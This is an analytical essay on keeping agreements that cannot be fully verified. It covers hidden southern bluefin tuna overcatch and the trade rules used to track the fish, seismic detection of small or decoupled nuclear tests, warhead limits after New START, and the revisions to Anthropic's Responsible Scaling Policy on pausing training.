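Because Japan bought most of the fish, investigators could look for the missing catch in its markets, much as firms in Stigler's theory look for secret discounts by counting lost customers. Scientists had suggested this in the late 1990s, but withdrew their first analysis because of doubts about the market statistics. In 2005, the Australian government produced its own analysis using evidence from its fishing industry, and Japan agreed to an independent review.

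Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product*, sets out the review panel's calculation. In simplified form, and leaving out a small quantity of fresh fish, it is:

Japanese catch = [(A/p − F)(1 − d)(1 − i)/r + E] × c

A is the weight of frozen southern bluefin sold in the Tokyo and Yaizu markets, and p is those two markets' share of all municipal wholesale sales. F is the weight of farmed fish, d is the proportion counted twice, and i is the proportion imported. Supermarket chains and others also buy directly, so r is the share of the Japanese catch that passes through wholesale markets. E is exports, and c converts the weight of cleaned fish to that of whole fish. The CCSBT's scientists then assumed that about 70% of each year's catch reached the market in one year and 30% in the next.

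The panel set p at 0.79 and i at 5%, but could not agree on double counting. One estimate of d was 4%, which covered fish counted both whole and after processing. The other was 12%, which also covered fish that moved from one market to another.

In an invented example, Tokyo and Yaizu sell 4,740 tonnes, which implies 6,000 tonnes in all municipal markets, of which 1,000 tonnes is farmed. If half the Japanese catch passes through wholesale markets, the estimated catch is 8,360 tonnes with 12% double counting and 9,120 tonnes with 4%, before adjusting for exports and converting weights. If 60% passes through the markets and double counting stays at 12%, the estimate falls to 6,967 tonnes. The share of direct sales, which nobody records, therefore affects the estimate more in this example than the double-counting rate, which divided the panel.

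The panel's report is confidential, but the CCSBT published the main results. According to Polacheck and Davies, these results imply about 178,000 tonnes of unreported catch from 1985 to 2005. From 1994 to 2005, catches exceeded members' agreed limits by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 tonnes a year. Japan's quota at the end of that period was 6,065 tonnes.

The timing suggests that the gap was more than an error in the formula. Until 1989, Japan's longline fleet reported catching less than its limit, so the limit did not restrict it. For 1984–1988, the market figures differ from Japan's reported catch by only −3% or 7%, depending on the assumption about double counting. From 1990, after the limit had begun to restrict the fleet, the unreported catch exceeded the reported catch overall. On this evidence, Japanese vessels respected the limit only until it restricted them. However, Polacheck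 and Davies caution that if more fish bypassed the wholesale markets than the panel assumed, there would also have been a large unreported catch before the limit became restrictive.

### Japan's response

The Japanese government admitted to a much smaller breach. It reported in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006) that the fleet had exceeded the 2005 quota by 1,790 tonnes, about a sixth of the average annual excess in the market estimates. It held the fleet's 2006 catch to 3,693 tonnes, gave each vessel its own quota and began to require tags on the fish. *Japanese Tuna Scandal Deepens*, an article in the diving magazine X-Ray Mag, claims that the government vetoed publication of the market review.

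Richard McLoughlin, the head of Australia's fisheries authority, accused the Japanese of having "stolen $2 billion worth of fish", according to United Press International's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006). New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, told the NZ Herald: "They are selling fish they have theoretically not caught."

The exact figures are doubtful because the panel assumed that 5% of the frozen wild fish in the markets was imported, while observers at Tokyo auctions from December 2007 found yearly shares of 29–47%. A sampling error inflated the later figures, and the corrected share for recent years is about 18–25%. If the true share before 2006 was 30%, the estimate of Japan's own catch would fall by about a quarter, from about 17,000 tonnes a year (Japan's quota plus the whole average excess) to about 12,600 tonnes, still twice the quota. The correction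 should probably be smaller, because Japan's later cuts would have raised the share of imports.

It is also unclear how the vessels caught so much fish. If they had hidden part of their catch on ordinary trips, vessels with observers should have recorded much higher catch rates than vessels without them, but Polacheck and Davies found little difference. Fishing outside the permitted season is a more plausible explanation, since the official season covered no more than 36% of the days on which registered vessels could have fished. Vessels may also have caught southern bluefin legally in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan never closed, and reported it as another species. Some of the fish could have come from non-members, but nobody reported their vessels fishing heavily in the main grounds.

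In October 2006, the CCSBT cut Japan's quota by about half. If Japanese vessels had caught the whole estimated excess of 133,000 tonnes, a cut of that size would take about 44 years to make up for it. The penalty was small compared with this estimate but large compared with the breach Japan admitted.

### The dispute over Australian farms

Japan had its own complaint, about how Australia measured its catch. Australian vessels catch young tuna in nets and tow them alive to farms at Port Lincoln, where workers fatten them for months before sale. The quota applies to the weight of the fish when caught, which nobody can measure without taking them out of the water. The industry therefore counts the fish as they enter the farm and multiplies the number by the average weight of a small sample.

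If the sampled fish are lighter than the rest, the fleet can exceed its quota without any false entry in a logbook. For example, 300,000 fish with an average sample weight of 15 kilograms count as 4,500 tonnes. If the true average is 18 kilograms, the catch is 5,400 tonnes, or 20% more. The catch can't be calculated exactly from the weight at harvest, because nobody knows exactly how much the fish have grown since they were caught.

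The CCSBT commissioned a second review alongside the one in Japan. *Independent Review of Australian Southern Bluefish Tuna Farming Operations Anomalies* (Battaglene, Fushimi and colleagues, 2006) examined whether the farms had received more fish than the quota allowed. Scoop's *New Zealand deeply concerned about bluefin tuna* reported that details of both reviews were confidential while members considered them. Japan and Australia, the two largest quota holders, thus suspected each other of overfishing, and both could point to real weaknesses in the other's figures.

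### What a member's breach implies about outsiders

The Philippines and South Africa had combined limits of 85 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the average excess in the market estimates. If other countries could not establish for more than 15 years that vessels were catching an extra 11,000 tonnes a year, they had little chance of noticing an extra 20 tonnes from a small outsider. The two countries may have complied almost perfectly, but their reported catches are weak evidence that they did.

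Such a long delay also weakens deterrence. If a country values next year's income at 90% of this year's, a loss that starts 15 years late matters only about a fifth as much to it as one that starts immediately. But a large member has more opportunity than a small outsider to take fish on this scale, so the Japanese case shows how little other countries could observe, not that non-members were cheating in the same way.

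Members still exceed their limits, though by much less. Indonesia, which joined in 2008, caught 457 tonnes over its limit in 2019 and 2020, according to the CCSBT (2025), and agreed to offset the excess with lower catches by 2026. This works out at 91 tonnes a year. As in OPEC+ compensation plans, the reductions match the excess, with nothing added for the delay. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern* (2025) reports that other delegations raised this record when Indonesia asked for a larger quota. A cooperating non-member with no prospect of a larger quota would have less reason to offset its excess catch.

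### Tracking the fish instead of the vessel

The CCSBT could not watch every vessel, so it came to rely more on controlling where people could sell the fish. From 2000, its members required each imported shipment of southern bluefin to have a document, signed by an official, stating where the fish came from. An outsider that wanted to sell in Japan therefore had to supply this document even though it had not accepted the treaty. But fish that Japanese vessels landed in Japan were not imports, so the scheme did not cover the breach that investigators later suspected.

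The catch documentation scheme that replaced it in 2010 closed this gap. It tracks fish from capture to first sale, including fish that vessels land in their own country, and requires a numbered tag on each whole fish. Officials can compare the tags and papers with a vessel's reported catch. However, at an auction in Yaizu in May 2022, Clarke observed that 3 of the 68 southern bluefin on sale had no tag, although tags can fall off. The CCSBT plans to replace the paper documents with electronic ones in April 2027.

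Individual records matter more now because the market comparison no longer works well. Clarke found that modest changes in its assumptions moved the estimate by up to 2,000 tonnes, and larger but still realistic changes moved it by up to 5,000, compared with Japan's reported catch of 6,452 tonnes in 2021. Traders told Clarke that sellers often buy back a fish when they dislike the price and auction it again, so the same fish may change hands up to seven times. The panel had not allowed for this double counting.

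A documentation scheme deters outsiders only if importing countries refuse fish without papers. Suppose a vessel can sell southern bluefin for $20 a kilogram in Japan and $8 elsewhere. Losing access to Japan then costs it $12,000 a tonne, whether or not anyone saw it fishing. Members' threat to refuse the fish is also easier to believe than oil producers' threat to start a price war, because members lose much less by carrying it out and their own fleets may gain from having less competition.

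The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, had already gone further in 1996, when it told its members to stop importing any Atlantic bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, three non-members whose vessels were undermining its limits. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and ICCAT lifted the ban on its fish soon afterwards. Honduras joined later. ICCAT also banned imports from Equatorial Guinea, which was a member, so the bans were not only a way to recruit outsiders.

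Panama's decision suggests that market access can persuade an outsider to accept limits, though Panama may have had other reasons to join. It is harder to tell whether bans reduced fishing, because a vessel's owner can register it in another country within weeks. ICCAT later banned bigeye tuna from Cambodia, Bolivia and Georgia, none of them traditional tuna-fishing nations. The same kind of registration appears in the southern bluefin trade, where Japanese import statistics that the CCSBT published in 2006 list 213 tonnes from Panama in one year, 131 tonnes from Equatorial Guinea and 92 tonnes from Belize.

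### Estimates of what non-members catch now

The CCSBT still has to estimate how much southern bluefin non-members catch. In *Estimates of unreported SBT catch by CCSBT non-cooperating non-member states*, Edwards and Hoyle (2023) took the number of hooks that non-members' vessels reported to other tuna commissions, counting only those set in places and seasons where members were also fishing for southern bluefin. They then multiplied the hooks by members' catch rates. They used Taiwan's rate for a low estimate, because its vessels mostly catch the fish by accident, and Japan's for a high one, because its vessels target it.

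| Year | Non-members' hooks (millions) | Estimated catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 28–72 |
| 2012 | 36 | 112–275 |
| 2016 | 39 | 318–756 |
| 2018 | 58 | 645–1,511 |
| 2020 | 65 | 482–1,160 |

The 2020 estimate equals about 3–7% of that year's total allowable catch. Chinese vessels accounted for 355–836 tonnes of it and vessels from the Seychelles for 105–265 tonnes. The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges suggest. A supplement to an earlier round of this work, *Estimates of SBT catch by CCSBT non-cooperating non-member states*, found that a single change to the analysis had raised previous estimates by 500–900%.

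The method also cannot detect restraint by non-members. The Seychelles has told the CCSBT that its vessels may fish for albacore, another tuna, in these waters but may not catch or keep southern bluefin, which is in effect a promise to catch none. Edwards and Hoyle's model still assigns it at least 105 tonnes, because it assumes that non-members' hooks catch southern bluefin at the same rate as members' hooks. If the Seychelles is keeping its promise, the estimate is wrong, but the country has no easy way to prove it.

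Tracking data provide only partial evidence of whether non-members catch southern bluefin. CCSBT's *Potential Non-Member Fishing Activity* (2025) identified more than 35 non-member longliners between March and August 2025 in an area where members catch the species. Most were Chinese and had fished there in earlier years. One Panamanian carrier apparently met vessels from this fleet 23 times in six weeks. A South Korean carrier apparently met two of the vessels, the first such meeting identified for a member's ship in recent years.

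Both carriers then sailed to China, which gave CCSBT members little chance to inspect the cargo. Position signals don't show what a vessel catches, so the longliners may have been catching other kinds of tuna. If they did catch southern bluefin and sold it in China, the document scheme would have had little effect, because it depends on members controlling the market. The secretariat encouraged members to inspect carriers that had met the fleet, and is looking into genetic tests for the fish. It had only US$4,120 left for outside analysis of vessel movements. By contrast, the United States, also a non-member, voluntarily sends the CCSBT trade data every quarter.

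The stock has been recovering despite the unrecorded catch. The CCSBT's 2026 assessment estimates that its capacity to reproduce is 28% of the level before fishing began (range 21–37%), up from 23% in 2023. Members expect to reach their rebuilding target of 30% by 2028, seven years early, and have raised the total allowable catch from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029. They allowed for plausible amounts of illegal and unreported fishing when they tested the procedure that sets this total, so their quotas are probably somewhat lower than if nobody fished outside the agreement.

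## Nuclear promises with no treaty in force: test moratoria and expired warhead limits

Seismometers on other continents can record a large nuclear explosion, so a country can't hide one. This has helped nuclear powers keep promises not to test, although no treaty banning all tests has come into force. Small explosions are much harder to detect, and the United States has accused Russia and China of carrying them out in secret. Counting warheads is even harder, because a missile looks the same from outside whether it carries one or eight.

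### The halt of 1958–61

In 1958, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. The Soviet government announced in March that it would stop testing and asked the other two to do the same. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then, President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop US tests for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain had made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then none of the three tested for almost three years.

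Eisenhower let his promise lapse at the end of 1959, saying only that he would give notice before resuming tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

The halt delayed new warheads, and American weapons scientists looked for work it still allowed. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory ran 35 "hydronuclear" experiments, in which the chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these were not weapons tests, and no foreign instrument could have detected them. Governments still argue about experiments of this kind.

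France did not join the testing halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961, because it did not want to stop before it had a weapon its allies already had. The Soviet Union treated France as part of the Western side and warned that further French tests could lead the Soviets to resume their own.

Four French tests were probably more of an excuse for the Soviet Union to resume testing than a cause. It was confronting the West over Berlin, and its designers wanted to try much larger bombs. It announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and tested on 1 September. By early November it had set off more than 50 further explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while the talks were still going on. The United States carried out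 an underground test within two weeks, but did not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. A country that prepares in secret can therefore gain a lead of several months.

### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, initially until the end of the year, and offered to extend the halt if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, doubted that it could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests.

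Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway, while the United States carried out about 20 tests. In December 1986, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. The halt had disadvantaged the Soviet Union little at first because it came straight after a series of tests, but the disadvantage grew as American scientists went on learning from their tests and Soviet scientists did not.

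Private scientists used the halt to show that they could monitor a test site. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American university scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. They had no explosions to record, but they could measure how quiet the ground was and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Both affect how small an explosion a nearby station can detect.

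A country that invites outside monitoring can also stop it when it matters most. The Soviet Union had voluntarily made its promise not to test easier to check, which outsiders seldom do. But when it resumed testing, it required the scientists monitoring its tests to switch off their instruments during each one.

### Moratoria since the 1990s

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, count nine that have not. Six of the nine have signed it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

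Countries that have signed the treaty have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, even though it is not in force. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat that purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). India and Pakistan have not signed, so they have no such duty and are complete outsiders.

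| Country | Moratorium since | Stated condition | Earlier tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1991 | Others, above all the United States, do not test | About 715 | No open test; US alleges very small ones |
| United States | 1992 | Law lets it resume if another country tests | Over 1,000 | No test |
| France | 1996 | None | About 210 | Test site closed |
| China | 1996 | None | 45 | No open test; US alleges secret ones |
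| India | 1998 | May resume in its supreme national interest | Six | No test |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Will not be first in the region to resume | Six | No test |
| North Korea | 2018 | Talks with the United States | Six | Renounced in 2020, but no known test since |

Most of these countries stopped just after finishing a series of tests. France paused in 1992, then resumed for six tests in 1995–96 before stopping for good. China kept testing until July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and announced their moratoria within weeks. A country gives up less by promising not to test when it has just run the tests it wanted, much as an oil producer gives up less by promising a cut from a record month.

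Governments have also continued moratoria when the conditions attached to them were not met. President Bill Clinton extended the American halt in July 1993 on the understanding that other countries would also refrain from testing. China tested that October, but Clinton did not resume American tests. The American halt also left Britain with nowhere to test, regardless of its own preference, because it had used the American site in Nevada since the 1960s.

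India gives up more by not testing than the older nuclear powers do, because it has data from so few tests. K. Santhanam, one of the scientists in charge of its 1998 tests, said in 2009 that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its planned yield, which the government denied. But another test would now put India's nuclear trade at risk. The group of countries that control nuclear exports agreed in 2008 to let it buy reactors and fuel, partly because of its moratorium, and under American law a test would end nuclear cooperation. Its partners can therefore use trade as an external penalty, of the kind Nordhaus proposed for climate. Pakistan has no such deal, and its promise depends mainly on India's. In 2016 it offered to turn the two promises into a bilateral agreement, but India has not accepted.

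### How small an explosion the network can detect

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network with four kinds of station, although the treaty is not in force. Seismic stations record waves through the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect xenon gas, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The complete network will have 337 facilities, including laboratories. It had 307 in February 2026, according to the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd.

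Radioactive xenon provides the best proof of an underground nuclear test, but it may take weeks to escape or never escape. Stations detected it about eight weeks after North Korea's test of February 2013. Analysts therefore usually have to judge a small underground event from its seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake moves rock sideways along a fault and produces stronger shear waves.

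The network was designed to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere in the world. Floyd's first statement on the alleged Chinese test, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), gave a lower threshold of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. At known test sites, records of past explosions can help analysts recognise new ones of only a few tons, according to a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin that Liang (2026) cites in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

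Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published a widely used relation between seismic magnitude (m) and yield in kilotons (Y) in 1992, based on Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Each tenfold fall in yield lowers the magnitude by 0.75. A country can lower it further by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. The strongest effect on record, from an American test in a salt cavity, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang also cites, put the likely factor in hard rock at 20 to 40.

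| Yield | Magnitude, ordinary test | Magnitude, decoupled in rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.2–3.5 |
| 0.1 kiloton | 3.70 | 2.5–2.7 |
| 0.01 kiloton | 2.95 | 1.7–2.0 |

The figures for the smallest explosions are rough, because most of the tests used to derive the relation were much larger. They still show why low thresholds lead to false alarms. The US Geological Survey estimates that the world has about 13,000 earthquakes a year with magnitudes from 4 to 4.9, but 1.3 million from 2 to 2.9.

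A relation fitted to one place can also give wrong yields elsewhere. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath Kazakhstan. A common relation for Nevada tests is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, so a magnitude of 6.1 implies about 490 kilotons there but only 160 in Kazakhstan. The difference mattered in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held up the agreement in the US Senate. In 1988, each government measured an explosion at the other's site, and the results supported scientists who thought American estimates of Soviet yields had been too high.

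### What "zero yield" forbids

The CTBT bans any nuclear explosion, however small, but does not define the term. Its negotiators understood it to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows because each split atom causes more than one other to split. Subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, are allowed, and the United States conducts them in tunnels in Nevada.

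Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at Middlebury College, told NPR in *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. The CTBTO's Group of Eminent Persons had already rejected that reading, saying that all signatories share the "zero-yield" understanding (CTBTO, 2019).

This standard forbids explosions far smaller than the network can identify. A hydronuclear experiment might release as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, about 500,000 times less than Floyd's threshold. A limit of 500 tonnes would have been easier to verify, but it would have allowed useful weapons tests, and countries would have argued about whether an explosion was 450 tonnes or 550. With a limit of zero, proof that an explosion was nuclear is enough to show a violation.

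A country that keeps to the zero-yield standard can't easily prove it. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) proposes that the five powers put standard neutron detectors at their test sites. These could show whether an experiment had set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the countries could install them before the treaty enters into force.

Tests that escape detection also tend to be less useful. According to the National Academies, experiments just above the critical point help mainly with safety and with checking computer codes and some simple designs. Explosions below 100 tons can help develop low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. A state that wants to gain more from a secret test therefore has to accept a higher risk of discovery or build a larger cavity.

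### The accusations against Russia and China

The United States has said for years in its compliance reports that Russia's activities were inconsistent with zero yield, and in later reports it accused Russia of supercritical tests. Russia denies this. The State Department also raised concerns about China in 2019, but did not conclude that it had broken the ban. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the department's April 2025 report did not mention any such Chinese tests.

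DiNanno (2026), a senior State Department official, made a much more specific charge in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, saying that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, hidden it by decoupling, and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext for its own tests. Floyd said, also on 6 February, that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test.

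Eleven days later, another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test and a magnitude of 2.75, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. Floyd (2026) confirmed in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

By the relation for Kazakhstan, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes, or one of 110 to 220 tonnes decoupled in rock. The signal is therefore about the right size for the kind of test DiNanno described, but a minor earthquake could also produce a signal of that size.

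The location is another problem for the American account. Yeaw placed the explosion at the Lop Nur test grounds, but JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are well over 100 km from the test site and about 60 km apart. This does not rule out a test, because location estimates for such weak signals can be very inaccurate.

Outside scientists also examined the event. Lewis found no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Yeaw maintained that the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining. The United States may have unpublished intelligence,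 but the public evidence does not prove the charge.

Inspectors might have found radioactive traces or a cavity if they had reached the site soon afterwards, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The CTBTO is preparing for them. Kommersant reported in November 2026 that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an inspection exercise in Namibia.

The accusation has consequences even without proof. In October 2025, President Donald Trump had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said that this did not mean nuclear explosions. But AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that Yeaw said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. If China did not test in 2020, a false alarm could end the American moratorium. The earlier calculations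 showed that a false alarm damages cooperation as much as a missed breach.

Efforts to improve detection can also arouse suspicion. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a large chemical explosion in Nevada. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as an experiment to help detect low-yield tests. The explosion imitated a decoupled test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Russia had questioned similar American experiments in 2023 and 2024. A week before the latest one, its foreign ministry said American statements about preparing for nuclear tests threatened the moratorium, RIA Novosti reported.

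### Low value or fear of the response?

Countries may refrain from nuclear testing because they would gain little from it, or because they fear how others would respond. American restraint fits the first explanation well. Rusten reports that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical or military need for explosive tests. Instead, it relies heavily on computer simulations and subcritical experiments, along with data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Russia is in a similar position.

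The moratorium helped make tests less valuable by giving American laboratories a reason to develop substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the United States would have tested without it. For the same reason, keeping such a promise can become easier over time, unlike leaving a growing oilfield idle.

The low value of further tests explains China's restraint much less well. China has tested only 45 times and is expanding its arsenal quickly, so it would probably learn more from new tests than the United States or Russia. But an open Chinese test would give both of them a reason to resume testing. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports the same concern about an American test, which specialists expected other countries to use as an opportunity to test and catch up. India would also learn a lot from testing, but the response could seriously harm its interests.

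Russia has said that its restraint depends on what others do. In November 2025, President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to prepare options for testing, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. A Russian envoy repeated a year later that any test by another country would call for "proportionate" countermeasures, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* (Comănescu, 2026). The threat is believable because Russia would gain some data from testing.

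A country that holds back for fear of the response may still be tempted by small tests. Suppose that an open test is worth 4 to it, that the others are certain to respond, and that their response leaves it worse off by 5 in every later period. By the earlier formula, the country holds back if d, the weight it gives the next period, is at least 4/(4 + 5), or 0.44. A small hidden test may be worth only 1, but if the chance of detection and response is one in ten, the expected loss falls to 0.5 per period and d must be at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A country with a d of 0.6 would therefore test in secret but never openly. The United States says China behaves this way, although the calculation is not evidence that it has.

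### Warhead limits after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters the offer sounded like a good idea but never accepted it.

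Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the United States would have bound itself unilaterally, since Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 (NIPP 2026). Putin's offer, however, was conditional on American restraint. It did not restore inspections, so the United States would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether Russia was complying. DiNanno objected mainly to the limits themselves, because they did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China, which he expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

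Reports in February described an informal understanding, reached in Abu Dhabi, that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. He also told an audience that the United States was no longer bound by the limits. By August, Kommersant was reporting that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

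In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count much of what New START limited. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large, so new ones are hard to hide. Satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. Under the treaty, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the covered objects under its nose cone. Both countries suspended these inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so nobody had checked a missile this way for almost six years when the treaty expired.

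An American Ohio-class submarine has 20 missile tubes in use, and each missile can carry up to eight warheads. Twelve such submarines would carry 960 warheads with four on each missile and 1,920 with eight, but a satellite picture would look the same in both cases. The higher total exceeds the old limit even without counting missiles on land. DiNanno said that the United States had kept spare capacity of this kind and could use it if the president ordered. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) quotes a Russian envoy who said the United States let the limits lapse for this reason.

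The two countries had made unverified promises before. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev promised similar measures, which Boris Yeltsin extended in 1992. These promises were not legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other's stores. DiNanno now claims that the United States kept its word while Russia modernised and expanded these forces. Independent estimates put Russia's stock of such warheads far below its 1991 level, so it probably did make large cuts. But many of the weapons were old and would have needed replacing anyway, and nobody outside Russia can say how many it destroyed because of the promise.

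## AI developers' promises to pause or delay training, 2023–2026

Some AI companies have promised to pause or delay training, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had done so. No agreement limiting training is in force, so these companies are acting as non-members. Everyone else mostly has to rely on what the companies say, because satellites can count missiles but can't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new AI model or answering customers' questions.

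Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing enormous amounts of it, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing software, and the training system rewards successful attempts. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals this file can run the model. A company can pause either stage, hold back a finished model, or stop its own researchers from using it, so a company that announces a "pause" may be giving up a lot or very little.

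### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article by a software engineer, describes this as the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. A rival being ahead was not enough to justify loosening the restrictions. However, Anthropic might loosen them, after consulting governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

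A revision in October 2024 greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if even one other developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 made a pause depend on the company's lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has one, the policy still calls for delay until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead runs out. Anthropic might therefore have to wait up to three months if it had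 a three-month lead, but without a lead it would not have to wait, however dangerous its model. It also has to estimate its lead without seeing what rivals have not yet released.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world does not become safer when one company stops and the others continue at full speed. A small oil producer that cuts output alone faces the same problem. The comparison is weaker if much of the danger comes from a company's own model, which thieves might steal or which might attack other computers, because a pause removes that danger whatever rivals do.

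Tech Trenches compares the timing of the change with Anthropic's valuations. Anthropic kept the promise as its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, then dropped it in the same month that it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The article does not claim that the money caused the change, and it accepts Kaplan's reasoning, but it objects that the promise did not last once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic does not appear to have paused any training under the old wording, so the promise may never have required any sacrifice.

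In *When AI builds itself*, a report Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing down. They wrote that Anthropic would pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under the February policy, Anthropic can delay alone for as long as its lead lasts. A joint pause could last much longer, but every rival would have to stop and someone would have to confirm that they had.

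A conditional promise can be a serious offer, as it was in the earlier oil example, so Tech Trenches is too quick to call Anthropic's June offer a pledge that "never has to be kept" on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse. But the others' restraint has to be checkable. If nobody can confirm that a rival has stopped training, Anthropic will never have to act on its promise, even if the rival has stopped.

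### What stopped in 2026, and what carried on

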